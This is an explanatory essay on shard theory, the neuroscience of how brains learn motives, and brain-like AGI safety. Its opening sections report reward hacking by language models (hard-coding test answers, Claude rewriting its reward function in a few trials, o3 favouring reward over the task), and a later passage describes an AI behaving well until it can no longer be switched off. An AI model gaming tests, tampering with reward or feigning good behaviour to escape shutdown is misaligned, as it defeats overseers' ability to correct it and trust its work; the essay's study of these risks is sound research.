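Turner returned to the strong claim in a later essay and withdrew one of his arguments for it. He had reasoned that reward could become a learner's main goal only if the learner thought about reward early in training, before other motives took hold. People come to love their friends long before they hear about dopamine, and he had assumed that AI systems would likewise form other motives before they learned about reward. But language models learn about reward during pre-training, so by Turner's theory reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about it from the start.

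He gives two other reasons for thinking reward optimizers are more likely than he thought in 2022. A model might learn from its training text that clever AI systems always chase reward, come to see itself as a clever AI system, and so chase reward too. Developers can also get models to adopt the priorities they want more easily than he expected, and he thinks this would hold for a developer who wanted a model to prioritize reward.

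Turner still defends the strong claim, and he denies that reward hacking refutes it. Developers often catch language models cheating, for instance by writing a program that contains the expected answers to its tests instead of one that does the job. Turner calls this *specification gaming*. The model has found an unintended way to produce output that scores well, but it may not care about the score itself. The AI company Anthropic ran an experiment that tried to lead its Claude model step by step towards rewriting its own reward function, and the model rewrote it in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

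That result only partly supports Turner, because rewriting the reward function is just one thing a reward optimizer might do, and he acknowledges that there is no experimental data on the others. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do this" might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating text about AI systems, or seeking reward, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues changed a model's beliefs about its grader, a method that can help rule out loose use of the word but can't easily show whether the model wants reward for its own sake or as a means.

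Turner has also made a falsifiable prediction. He doesn't expect anyone to publish a convincing demonstration of a system that, after ordinary reinforcement learning, chooses extra reward over completing its task more than 70% of the time. A demonstration would count only if the system did this across varied tasks and tried to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whoever assigns the reward. A second prediction concerns whether reinforcement learning alone could produce such behaviour in a model that had never read about badly behaved AI.

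Turner's prediction is harder to refute than the original claim, because a counterexample has to involve a system interfering with the signal. The o3 model that answered 4 when asked for an odd number put the reward ahead of the task, as a reward optimizer would. But even a model that did this every time wouldn't refute the prediction, because it would only be giving the answer it expected to score well, without interfering with the scoring.

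### Nine separate commitments

Someone can accept everything so far about reward without believing in shards. Chan divides the programme into nine theses, which makes it easier to see what else its supporters are committed to and how to test it. He suggests some of the tests below, and the others follow from the theses.

| Thesis | How researchers could test it |
|---|---|
| 1. A learner consists of shards | They first need a definition precise enough to find a shard in a network |
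| 2. Most shards concern things in the learner's world model, not raw sensations | Change what the learner believes about an object while its sensory input stays the same |
| 3. Active shards bid for plans with tactics that past reward strengthened | Not yet possible, because nobody has specified what a bid is or how the planner combines bids |
| 4. The reward function is a poor guide to what the learner pursues | Separate reward from the things that usually go along with it, and see which the learner follows |
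| 5. Shards that plan ahead take control | Track each shard's influence during training, once someone can identify shards |
| 6. Values depend heavily on early experience and little on the network's architecture | Train networks with different data orders, random starting points and architectures |
| 7. Designers can reliably shape values through the schedule of rewards | Predict a network's values from its training plan, then train it and look |
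| 8. Designers needn't treat "goal misgeneralization" as a separate problem | Depends largely on thesis 7 |
| 9. The theory describes people well | Compare it with findings from psychology, neuroscience and genetics |

The biggest obstacle is the lack of a definition of "shard". Chan accepts that capable agents have world models and that something like reinforcement learning shapes what goes on inside them. But he doesn't know how to identify a shard in a neural network, or even in himself. He suggests starting with small reinforcement-learning agents such as the one in the coin game, though one reader doubted that the tools for interpreting networks were good enough yet.

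As an example of Thesis 5, a shard for staying healthy might steer you away from a sweet shop, so the sweets-shard never becomes active, gets no reward, and slowly loses influence. In Chan's toy version, each shard has a score, and the learner follows each one with a probability that depends on its score, as the joke program's choice depended on its weights. If the two shards have equal scores, the learner follows each one half the time. If the health-shard scores 3 points higher, the learner follows it about 95% of the time. Chan agrees that learners will probably become more goal-directed during training, but he thinks the shards might merge or compromise instead of one group taking over.

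Some evidence on thesis 6 already exists. When researchers fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, several times with different random seeds and data orders, the resulting models generalized differently, which supports the claim about early experience. Architecture seems to matter more than shard theorists expect, at least in small networks. In one study of clock arithmetic, a one-layer transformer learned to add using 3 to 5 key frequencies, while another type of network of similar size used up to 50. Learning clock arithmetic is very different from learning values, though, and Chan says he is confused about whether the architecture will matter in larger systems.

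The same study counts against thesis 7, on which the programme's practical promise mostly rests. The frequencies that the transformer settled on also varied with the random seed, even though each run used the same data in the same way. Designers can choose the order of a learner's experiences, so a large effect of order would help them, but not if the random starting point has an equally large effect. Chan thinks some procedure for reliably shaping values must exist in principle, but expects it to be hard to find.

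Thesis 8 goes further than most alignment researchers would. They usually split the problem in two: writing a reward function that captures what people want, and getting the learner to pursue it faithfully. Shard theorists think both parts will probably fail, but that the errors could cancel out. If designers understood the process well enough, a flawed reward function could still produce good values in a learner, just as a good parent needn't reward a child's actions in exact proportion to their worth. Chan likes the idea of solving both parts together, but he still finds the split useful because it lets researchers work on better human feedback without solving everything else at the same time.

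### The diamond maximizer

Turner tried to show how this could work in practice with a test problem from MIRI, which asks for a description of how to build an AI that reliably maximizes the amount of diamond in the world. This is a much simpler target than human welfare. Turner described in detail how people could train a robot by pressing a reward button when it did the right things with diamonds, so that it would come to care about diamonds and then protect that value as it grew more capable.

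Nate Soares of MIRI raised four objections. He thinks the training would at first produce only a fairly stupid robot that moves towards diamonds. To make it intelligent, people would have to reward it in situations where it needs to think, and those rewards would create other motives, such as a drive to understand the world or use its memory efficiently. The robot would also pick up motives that resemble the intended one, such as a liking for glittering things, stones cut in a certain style or being near diamonds.

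Soares's third objection is that Turner gives no reason to expect a robot with a diamond-shard and dozens of other shards to settle on diamonds once it is clever enough to reflect on its conflicting motives. People have conflicting motives too. Most of us couldn't bring ourselves to kill a hundred thousand people one after another, yet someone can drop a nuclear bomb. A person who notices this inconsistency might decide to care about strangers they can't see, or might decide that their horror at killing face to face was just squeamishness. It's hard to predict which, and the motive they feel more strongly doesn't always win.

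Finally, he argues that even success would not serve the problem's purpose. MIRI posed the problem because anyone who knew how to aim an AI at one exact target would have learned something important about aiming AI in general. A robot that makes a fair amount of diamond but spends most of its resources on other things would show much less.

The objection about intelligence is weaker for language models than for a robot that starts from nothing, because a language model gets much of its ability to think from pre-training. It still applies to some extent, since developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning to improve models' reasoning, and this could create motives that nobody intended. Turner would reject the last objection because he doesn't think alignment requires an AI's values to match the intended ones exactly. He says in the title of another post that alignment "allows 'nonrobust'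 decision-influences", and he would presumably be satisfied with an AI that cared about people among other things, as people do.

Defenders of shard theory argue that a learner's existing shards will guide how it reflects on its goals. On this view, a robot that cares about diamonds won't knowingly adopt goals that its present shards would regard as bad. A critic replied that the shards might make a mistake, since they aren't necessarily very smart, or might choose goals that suit the AI but not us. The theory doesn't rule out either outcome, because it doesn't explain how shards resolve their conflicts.

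### Is it new, and is it a theory?

A reviewer of Pope and Turner's main essay on human values thought most of its claims were true, or nearly so, but that almost none of the true ones were original. Researchers who see the brain as a prediction machine, or the mind as a collection of agents, had already published most of them. The reviewer found the newer claims confused, including the claim that genes can't directly specify human values. Shard theory's new vocabulary also made it harder for alignment researchers to find the older work, and harder for people from other fields to contribute. But the theory got many more people talking about the structure of human values, including some at AI companies.

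Chan contrasted shard theory with models of the mind as a set of "subagents". Someone who had written an earlier series of posts on subagents replied that his own model also had competing bids shaped by past reward. Chan agreed that this model was closer to shard theory than to the subagent models he had in mind.

Turner has had several arguments about who first understood what reward does. He was frustrated when people told him his point about reward was obvious but, in his view, kept making the mistake. He later reread an earlier essay, *Utility ≠ Reward*, and gave its author more credit. These disputes don't affect whether shard theory's claims are true, but if the claims come mostly from older theories, the evidence for and against those theories applies to shard theory too.

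Ngo's more damaging complaint is that shard theory isn't a theory or even a hypothesis, because it mostly restates what many machine learning researchers assume by default, that a network is a bundle of heuristics. He thinks the interesting question is how simple heuristics combine into something that pursues goals. His example is that ordinary people care about others' welfare in some situations and not others, but some of them become utilitarians who try to maximize it everywhere. In his view, shard theorists were so keen to deny that minds are rational maximizers that they neglected to explain how something like one could develop.

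Another critic described the gap more concretely. Early in Turner's story, the robot has rules like "if there is a diamond nearby, go to it". Later, it has shards with beliefs and desires that negotiate with one another. The critic asked how the rules become shards of this kind. How a machine becomes an agent was already the main unanswered question, and the critic's objection was that shard theory moves that question inside the machine without answering it.

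Turner agreed that there was a substantial gap and said he was trying to sketch, in rough code, how a mind made of shards could reflect on its plans. He has also said that calling shard theory a theory may have been a mistake. But he rejected the comparison with a bundle of heuristics, because to him it suggested shallow statistical rules. He meant heuristics that link together and build on one another until they amount to intelligence, and he cared most about the order in which they develop.

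This is a real difference in emphasis, but it doesn't answer Ngo. Saying that heuristics gradually build up into intelligence only describes what needs to be explained. A theory would have to specify which combinations of heuristics form under which training, and Pope and Turner had not yet done this.

Turner said he burned out before getting past the introductory material. He felt he was failing to convey his intuitions, and he was tired of people who didn't seem to understand the ideas telling him that everyone already knew them or had invented them first. More theory also seemed less important when he had not yet confirmed his basic suspicion that real networks develop several motives that depend on the situation. He mostly stopped posting and began running experiments, and he later found evidence for it in a network trained to solve mazes.

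## What is known about how people acquire their motivations?

Shard theory's account of the friend's smile is partly a claim about brains, and neuroscientists were studying how brains learn from reward long before shard theory. The most detailed evidence comes from monkeys, mice and rats, because researchers can record their brain activity while controlling what they eat and drink. Studies of people are less direct and mostly concern short learning tasks or differences between adults.

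### Dopamine as a prediction error

Neurons in the midbrain release the chemical dopamine into areas involved in motivation and choice. Cocaine is addictive partly because it prolongs dopamine's effects. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reviewed recordings from monkeys which suggested that these neurons signal the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected, rather than reward itself.

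A monkey got a drop of fruit juice if it touched a lever when a small light came on. At first, most of its dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons fired less than usual exactly when the juice was due.

Schultz and his co-authors explained this pattern with an algorithm from computer science called temporal difference learning. At each step, the learner computes the error in the forecast that its value function V has made:

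δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, V(s) is the forecast before this step, V(s′) is the forecast after it, and γ is the discount on later rewards. If δ is positive, things have gone better than expected. The learner corrects V(s) by adding δ times a learning rate.

Suppose a light is always followed by a reward of 1, the learning rate is 0.1 and γ is 1. Nothing follows the reward, so V(s′) is 0 when the reward arrives. The light comes on without warning, so the predicted value just before it is also 0, and the error when it appears equals the value learned so far for the light.

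| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice arrives | New forecast for the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.271 |

After 44 trials the forecast is about 0.99. Nearly all of the error now comes at the light instead of the juice, as in the trained monkeys. If the juice then doesn't arrive, the error is 0 − 0.99, or −0.99, which corresponds to the drop in firing.

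The same equation explains an older finding called blocking. Once a rat has learned that a light predicts food, it learns nothing about a sound played with the light, because the food is no longer a surprise. If dopamine works this way, then in shard theory's example your brain learns a lot from your friend's smile the first few times and very little once you expect it.

The table treats the delay between light and juice as a single step. The full model divides it into many short steps, each with its own adjustable weight, so it can also learn when the juice is due. Schultz and colleagues admitted that almost nothing was known about how the brain keeps track of a stimulus over time.

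They also recognised that a single number can't distinguish between kinds of reward. The neurons responded in the same way to a morsel of apple and a drop of juice, so an animal that learned from this signal alone might learn to approach food when it was thirsty. Other parts of the brain must identify the reward, which means that a prediction error can strengthen a motive without determining what the motive is about.

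### Forwards or backwards?

The prediction-error account became the dominant theory of dopamine. The most serious recent challenge to it is *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022). The paper proposes that animals learn mainly by looking back in memory, when something important happens, for what came before it, rather than by forecasting what will follow a cue.

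The two methods can give very different answers. Suppose a bell rings 10 times and food follows every time, but food also arrives 30 times without a bell. Looking forwards, the bell predicts food perfectly, but looking backwards, it came before only 10 of the 40 meals. On the backward-looking theory, dopamine signals whether an event is important enough for the animal to learn its cause.

Jeong's team measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens core, the area where support for the prediction-error theory was strongest, and ran eleven tests for which the theories imply different results. In the simplest, mice that had never been in an experiment got drops of sugar water at random times, about 12 seconds apart on average. The dopamine response to sugar grew in every mouse, whereas the prediction-error theory implies that it should shrink slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that place.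 The mice had licked eagerly from the first drop, so they weren't just slowly learning that they liked it.

Other tests used a tone followed by sugar. The dopamine response to the tone had peaked by the time the mice began licking in anticipation, although the two should develop together under the prediction-error account. When the researchers stopped giving sugar, the mice stopped licking, but the tone still triggered dopamine long afterwards. In another test, one cue predicted a second cue, which predicted sugar, and the researchers suppressed dopamine neurons from the second cue until the sugar arrived. All of the mice learned the task, although under the standard model they should have learned nothing.

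These results count heavily against the usual version of the prediction-error theory, but Jeong and colleagues are cautious in their conclusions. They think the theory is currently impossible to refute, because a defender can always change its assumptions about how an animal divides up time. They also measured only one brain area, and their own model contains a kind of prediction error, about how often events happen.

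Papers from the last two years continue the dispute. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that animals learn faster per reward when rewards are further apart. It also reports that, counting only trials on which the reward was missing, a dopamine burst at the cue emerged after about 25 trials and a dip at the missing reward after about 107. In standard prediction-error models, the two responses should develop together or the dip should come first. A modified model might fit these results if animals learned that the cue predicts a reward before they learned when to expect it.

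Qian and colleagues got a result that favours the forward-looking theory. When they gave animals extra rewards, the link between a cue and its reward weakened more if the extra rewards came unannounced than if another cue preceded them. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that the animals may have treated the two cues as one, in which case a cue still preceded every reward. This is possible, but it gives the backward-looking theory some of the flexibility that its supporters criticise in the forward-looking one.

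Dopamine also sometimes rises gradually as an animal approaches a reward. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* finds that whether this happens depends on the interval between trials. The backward-looking theory explains this finding fairly naturally, and prediction-error models can accommodate it with extra assumptions. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* still uses prediction errors to model experiments with extra rewards, and considers whether a burst of dopamine also prompts the animal to act.

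Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, question a different part of the standard view. They presented the cue after the reward instead of before it. Animals still learned about the cue, but not if the researchers suppressed dopamine neurons as the reward gave way to the cue. They conclude that dopamine errors teach animals about relationships between events in general, not just how good things are. If they are right, the same signal helps build an animal's picture of the world as well as its motives.

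Shard theory could be true under any of these outcomes, because it requires the brain to connect a reward with what came before it, and all the proposed mechanisms do that. But predicting which motives a given history of rewards would produce requires knowing which mechanism is right, as the example of the bell shows.

### Wanting something that was never rewarding

The research above concerns how animals learn from rewards they have had. *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) showed that an animal can also suddenly want something it has only ever disliked.

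The researchers trained 12 rats with metal levers that slid out of the walls. When one lever appeared, along with a sound, they squirted salty water into the rat's mouth through a tube. The water was 9% salt, about three times as salty as seawater, and the rats reacted with disgust. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, signalled sugar water, and a third lever signalled nothing. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

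After at least 50 such pairings, the rats got injections that made their brains react as though their bodies were short of sodium. Laboratory rats get plenty of salt, so they had never been in this state. The next day the researchers presented the levers without any salt or sugar. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it, and they pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. They had not yet tasted the salt water in their new state, so they could not have learned that they would now like it.

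The change was specific to the salt lever, as the rats showed no more interest than before in the sugar lever and almost none in the lever that signalled nothing. When they tasted the salt water later that day, they mostly seemed to enjoy it. When the researchers retested the rats after their sodium levels had recovered, the salt lever had become partly repulsive again.

A forecast built only from past experience can't explain this. The salt lever's V would be negative after 50 unpleasant experiences, and it should rise only after the rat has tasted the salt again and found it pleasant. Robinson and Berridge use a model that adds the body's present state to what the animal has learned. In simplified form:

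wanting = r + log κ + γV(s′)

Here r is the learned value of the cue and κ represents the body's state. In training κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the cue keeps its learned value. If the lever's learned value is −1 and κ stays at 1, the rat avoids the lever. If salt hunger raises κ to 20, log κ is about 3, and adding this to −1 raises the lever's value to about 2.

The formula describes the reversal but doesn't fully explain it. A general rise in κ would have made the sugar lever more attractive too, and that didn't happen. The rats must have remembered that this lever meant saltiness, and something in their brains must have made saltiness attractive as soon as they needed salt. They must have remembered the taste itself rather than how pleasant it was, since it had never been pleasant.

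However, in some earlier experiments, salt-deprived rats didn't take actions that would have got them salt until they had tasted it again while deprived. Robinson and Berridge think their own rats did better because a distinctive cue was in front of them. They also acknowledge that practice with the sugar lever may have made the rats more likely to find a lever attractive, although this wouldn't explain why the rats ignored the third lever.

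The mechanism isn't settled either. Rats that had seen the lever while deprived showed much more activity in the brain's dopamine-related circuits. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens had no effect on salt appetite.

The result doesn't refute reinforcement learning as such. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* describes a learner whose reward depends on how far its body is from a healthy balance, so salt is rewarding when the body lacks it. This model reproduces how dopamine responses to salt change with need. But to explain the rats' first approach to the lever, a model must also let the animal use what it knows about the lever before getting any reward from it.

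This is a problem for the simplest version of shard theory. Nothing good had ever followed the salt lever, so no reward could have strengthened a habit of approaching it. Innate structure had supplied the rewards during training, as shard theorists would expect, but it also affected what the rats wanted at the moment of choice. People have bodily needs too, so a theory of human motives that included only past rewards would be incomplete.

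### Learning for other people, and from them

Salt hunger is very different from caring about a friend, but some experiments on people get a little closer by adapting the same learning equations to rewards that go to someone else. In *Increased Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Activity in Adolescence Benefits Prosocial Reinforcement Learning*, participants learned by trial and error which choices brought rewards, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for another person. The researchers estimated each participant's learning rate and looked for brain activity that varied with the prediction errors.

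Participants who rated themselves higher on cognitive empathy, the ability to understand what others think and feel, did better when learning for someone else, even after the researchers controlled for how well they learned for themselves (correlation 0.30). They also had lower learning rates when learning for others (correlation −0.26).

The better learners had lower learning rates. A high rate can be a handicap when a good choice is rewarded only most of the time. Suppose you estimate that a choice is rewarded 80% of the time, and then it goes unrewarded once. With a learning rate of 0.5, your estimate falls to 40% and you may switch to a worse choice. With a rate of 0.1, it falls only to 72%. The more empathic participants seem to have combined information from more trials before changing their minds.

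More empathic participants also showed a larger difference between responses to errors affecting the other person and errors affecting themselves (a correlation of 0.31) in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a frontal brain area that helps compute how good things are. So people can use something like a prediction error to learn what benefits others. But the correlations are modest and don't establish whether empathy improves learning or the other way round. The experiment also can't explain how people come to care about another person's gain, because its participants already cared to some extent.

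*The social transmission of empathy relies on observational reinforcement learning* is more relevant to that question, because the participants' concern itself changed. Participants rated their empathy for people in pain and watched others who responded with a lot of empathy or very little. Watching these people raised or lowered the participants' own ratings. A learning model closely predicted this change from the difference between what participants expected others to feel and what they observed. Brain responses to another person's pain also changed in the anterior insula, where activity had tracked the empathy ratings before any learning took place.

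This is fairly good evidence that the people around us can change how much we feel for others, and the brain measurements make it less likely that participants merely adjusted their answers to fit in. But participants only watched. Nobody praised them for being kind or punished them for being callous, as parents and friends do, and approval and disapproval may have quite different effects. A changed rating in an experiment also doesn't show that someone would give up an evening to help.

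### Miller's objection from heritability

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks shard theory leaves out most of what genes do. In *The heritability of human values* (2022), he calls it a relatively "blank slate" theory. He accepts that it includes some inborn rewards, but objects to the idea that a few crude ones are enough and experience builds the rest. He mainly disputes the assumption that the cortex starts out roughly random.

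Most of his evidence comes from studies of twins. Identical twins share essentially all their genes and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people, so if identical twins are more alike in some respect, genes are probably part of the reason. Researchers use such comparisons to estimate heritability:

heritability = variation due to genetic differences / total variation

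Miller cites a review of 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, in which the average heritability was 0.49. Political values are about 0.40 heritable. Researchers have also found some heritability in religious belief, moral intuitions, food preferences and attitudes to dishonesty. Growing up in the same household usually made little difference. Miller adds that the heritability of intelligence rises from about 0.20 in infancy to about 0.80 in adulthood. But he would expect shard theory to predict that it falls as people gain experience.

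Heritability is the share of the variation among people that comes from genetic differences, not the extent to which genes shaped any one person. Genes are the reason people have two legs, but the heritability of leg number is low because most people who don't have two legs lost one through accident or illness. Heritability also depends on the population. If genetic differences contribute 4 units of variation in a personal value and differences in experience contribute 6, its heritability is 0.4. If everyone had a more similar upbringing, so that experience contributed only 1 unit, heritability would rise to 0.8, although the genes would work as before.

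In *Heritability is a poor, if not unhelpful, measure*, Fuentes and Bird (2022) deny that heritability measures the relative contributions of nature and nurture, or even the variation that genes cause. They describe it as correlational and think human culture makes it particularly unsuitable for explaining behaviour. Even if heritability does measure the variation that genes cause, a value can be highly heritable although everyone learns it. Twin studies also mostly compare people within one society, so they can't measure what all of those people have learned from it.

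Miller acknowledges that behaviour genetics explains statistical variation in traits, not the mechanism by which they develop. But the assumption he attacks is about mechanism, so his evidence against it is indirect. When a commenter on *The heritability of human values* told him that heritability couldn't support his claims, Miller asked what measure of genetic influence would be better. The commenter had none to offer, but still agreed that human values were largely genetic.

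Byrnes and Pope both replied to Miller, and neither denied that values are heritable. Pope guessed that genes explain roughly half of the variation in a typical trait, including values. He said that shard theory concerns how genes influence values, and that it probably rules out only extreme genetic determinism.

Byrnes suggested how learned values could be heritable. If people differ genetically in what they find rewarding, they will tend to end up with different values, even if they learn all of them. He imagined Alice, whose inborn reward function makes authoritarian ideas appealing to her. She never hears such ideas as a sheltered child, but she comes across them as an adult, when she meets more people and reads more, and she likes them. Genes would then matter more as she got older, so the twin studies' finding that their influence grows with age doesn't have to conflict with values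 being learned. This is only a possible explanation, and Byrnes said he didn't know what kind of reward function could have this effect.

The dispute about the cortex is partly a misunderstanding. Miller cited studies that found genetic influence on the structure of every brain region, including the cortex. Byrnes agreed that genes determine the cortex's large-scale wiring, and thought this biased each area towards learning certain kinds of pattern. The disputed claim was that the connections are random *locally*, so each area still has to learn the patterns. Artificial image-recognition networks similarly have a designed layout and random initial weights.

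Pope and Turner argued that genes can't directly make someone fear death, because each brain learns the concept of death and stores it in slightly different neurons, which genes have no way of finding. Miller objected that the same reasoning would prevent genes from building a spine or a retina. The comparison is weak, because genes don't need to locate anything a person has learned to build a spine. But Pope and Turner's argument rules out only the direct route. Byrnes thought genes could still produce a specific fear indirectly, by influencing what a person learns.

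Miller's better objection is that shard theorists considered how genes build a brain but ignored what evolved motives are for. He gave the example of jealousy, where researchers who assumed it was simply learned had overlooked differences between sexual jealousy and jealousy over resources. Genes can also rely on features common to every child's world, so a motive may depend on experience and still develop in nearly everyone because evolution favoured it. Calling such a motive "learned" is accurate but can discourage people from asking why it takes the form it does.

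The heritability figures refute any theory on which genes make no difference to people's values, but shard theory allows for genetic influence. The figures are some evidence against calling the inborn reward system "crude", a word Byrnes wouldn't have used. He guessed that the system would take thousands of lines of code to describe, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult likes. The salt experiment involved only 12 rats, but it is stronger evidence against explaining motives by past reward alone, because the researchers changed one thing in each animal and saw its motives change.

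### Values that last

Byrnes also complained that Pope and Turner use "values" for what he would call desires, such as his liking for a brand of chocolate, a river and a neighbour. Wanting to be honest seems different, at least when someone has thought about it, approves of it, and sticks to it when a lie would be easier. Prediction errors could explain why a child stops lying to a parent who always finds out, but they don't obviously explain why the same person, at forty, tells a stranger about a mistake nobody would have noticed.

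The experiments above weren't designed to explain how people acquire their motivations. The animals learned about juice, sugar and salt over days or weeks, and the human participants learned during an experiment. Nobody followed the participants for years to see which motives lasted, or asked them to choose between something they wanted and a principle they endorsed. The salt-hungry rats reversed a strong aversion in a day. People feel bodily needs too, but a hungry person may refuse to steal food, and the model with κ has no term for that refusal.

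Twin studies cover long periods. Miller cites findings that genes explain the stability of people's traits better than the lasting effects of early experience do. This suggests that some of the stability comes from inborn differences that keep acting throughout life, rather than from values fixed in childhood. But a trait can be stable without reflection, and these studies don't separate the values people have examined from those they haven't. Byrnes remarks that adults' values drift, and that people generally don't try to prevent it and wouldn't know how if they did. When someone holds on to a value for decades because they believe in it, it is still unclear how much of its persistence comes from reflection and how much from temperament, habit and the approval of their friends.

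## How does brain-like AGI safety use neuroscience?

Byrnes thinks the approval of friends explains much of why people stick to their principles. On his account, an inborn circuit rewards people for being liked, and over the years these rewards turn into pride in being a certain kind of person, such as an honest one. Someone who takes pride in honesty has a reason to admit a mistake that nobody would have noticed.

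This hypothesis is part of Byrnes's research on making brain-like AGI safe. In *My AGI safety research*, he expects someone to reverse-engineer or reinvent the cortex-centred learning algorithm that makes people intelligent. He guesses that language models will level off before they get that far. Whoever builds such a machine will have to write a reward function for it, and he hopes studying the human brain will give ideas for what to put in it.

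### The part that learns and the part that steers

Byrnes sorts brain areas by whether they learn from scratch. The *Learning Subsystem*, which he puts at more than 90% of the brain, includes the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum. Its connections start out locally random, and all its knowledge comes from experience. The *Steering Subsystem* is mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Genes specify its circuits, which supply the reward, treating pain as bad and eating when hungry as good.

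He believes the brain runs a version of *actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning* that computer scientists have not yet invented. "Model-based" means the learner predicts what a plan would lead to before acting on it. The "critic" is the value function, which rates the plan. If you are hungry and think of going to the kitchen, you picture the food, your value function rates the plan highly, and you get up. The Steering Subsystem supplies reward when you eat. If the food is worse than you expected, the prediction error lowers the rating for next time.

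The reward function therefore evaluates a plan only after it has been carried out. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes uses this to explain why people refuse to try a highly addictive drug, much as Turner's robot left its reward button alone. Their value function rates the plan badly, so they never take the drug and never get the reward. Some people with a drinking problem take disulfiram, a medicine that makes alcohol unpleasant, which in effect edits their own reward function. We approve of this because we sympathize with the person, but a programmer would be less happy if an AI edited its reward function to protect its existing desires.

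According to *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, all human desires, including the desire for justice, come directly or indirectly from the innate reward function. One of Byrnes's reasons is that reinforcement learning programs don't develop good intentions without a reward function that leads to them. MuZero, a program that learned to play board games and video games, would act at random forever if its reward were always zero. Byrnes also points to small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and aggression, and expects people to have them too. These are reasons to think social motives have innate roots, but they don't show that every motive does. Many evolutionary psychologists also reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch.

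### An empty slot in the source code

Programmers who use reinforcement learning today usually start with an obvious reward function, such as the score in a game. If they don't like what the program does, they switch it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. Byrnes expects the first builders of brain-like AGI to work the same way, and to get impressive and profitable results for some time. The method fails once an AI can foresee being switched off for behavior its programmers dislike, because it can then behave well until they can no longer switch it off.

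If the programmers notice the problem in time, they may look in the research literature for a reward function that would work, and Byrnes wants the literature to contain one.

He separates two questions about the brain in *15. Conclusion*, the last post of his series, which he revised in January 2026:

- (A) How does the brain's reinforcement learning algorithm work?
- (B) What exactly is the reward function?

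Researchers can study A while knowing very little about B. They need only one way to reward an animal and one way to punish it, so it is enough to know that rats like cheese and dislike electric shocks. Most research on reward and learning is about A, including the dispute over whether dopamine signals are forward-looking or backward-looking.

Byrnes has the impression that neuroscientists have written many thousands of papers on A and practically none that address B directly. This seems too strong for bodily needs, since the models of salt appetite were built to explain what makes salt rewarding. It is more plausible for the innate rewards behind friendship and morality, which he considers most important.

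Byrnes thinks that working out what the brain rewards matters much more for safety than working out how it learns. Anyone who builds brain-like AGI will already have working learning algorithms, but they may have no idea what to reward. Progress on the learning algorithms might also bring dangerous AGI sooner. He rates research programmes out of five stars, giving five to reverse-engineering human social instincts and minus five to working out the details of the brain's learning algorithms.

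### How could a circuit reward another person's happiness?

Genes can build a circuit that responds to sugar on the tongue, but it is much harder to see how they could build one that responds to a friend's happiness. As Pope and Turner argued, genes cannot locate the neurons that store a learned concept. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), the latest version of a paper Byrnes first published in 2024, calls this a symbol grounding problem and sketches an indirect solution.

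In his simplest example, genes can build a detector that triggers a bad feeling when a large spider is in view, but they can't build one for the belief that a large spider is somewhere behind you. If negative reward came only from seeing a spider, you could close your eyes and feel better, and you would soon learn not to worry about spiders you can't see.

Byrnes proposes that the brain also learns to predict its own innate reactions, and that the Steering Subsystem gives real reward or punishment based on these predictions. Thinking about a hidden spider has a lot in common with seeing one, so it triggers a similar prediction, and you keep feeling bad until you believe the spider has gone. People can therefore get reward or punishment just by thinking, which few artificial learners can do.

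Caring about a friend takes a few more steps. Innate detectors respond to faces, voices, ways of walking and gentle touch, and a learned predictor extends their response to moments when you are only thinking about the friend. Your brain also forms concepts of your own emotions, which the Steering Subsystem can recognise because they occur alongside bodily states that it helps to produce. When you think of your friend being delighted, the concept of delight briefly becomes active in your own brain. The Steering Subsystem then receives a signal for thinking about a person and a signal for pleasure, and it responds with reward, which Byrnes calls *Sympathy Reward*.

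What the circuit does depends on whether you regard the person as a friend or an enemy, and on how strongly thoughts of them arouse you. A rough formula, much simpler than his model, would be:

reward = side × importance × feeling

Side is +1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy. Feeling is positive if you think the person is pleased and negative if you think they are unhappy. If a friend has an importance of 2 and a feeling of −3, your reward is −6, and you want to help. If the person is an enemy instead, your reward is +6, and you enjoy their misfortune.

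The result also depends on whether the other person is thinking about you. If they are, their pleasure produces *Approval Reward*, which makes you want people you like and admire to think well of you. Byrnes believes that the same circuits produce both sympathy and approval, and that two kinds of everyday situation trigger them.

| | The other person has a feeling | The other person has a feeling about you |
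|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy | Approval Reward: you want them to like and admire you |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight |

You can get Approval Reward while alone. You can get some by realising that a confusing remark you heard an hour ago was a compliment, and you can get a little at any time by imagining how you would look to people you admire. If your friends like baggy jeans, putting on a pair makes you feel slightly proud, and so does making fun of a stranger in skinny jeans. Byrnes wouldn't be surprised if some people rewarded themselves this way 10,000 times a day without noticing. He thinks pride consists of these small rewards and can turn a wish to be liked into a wish to be honest.

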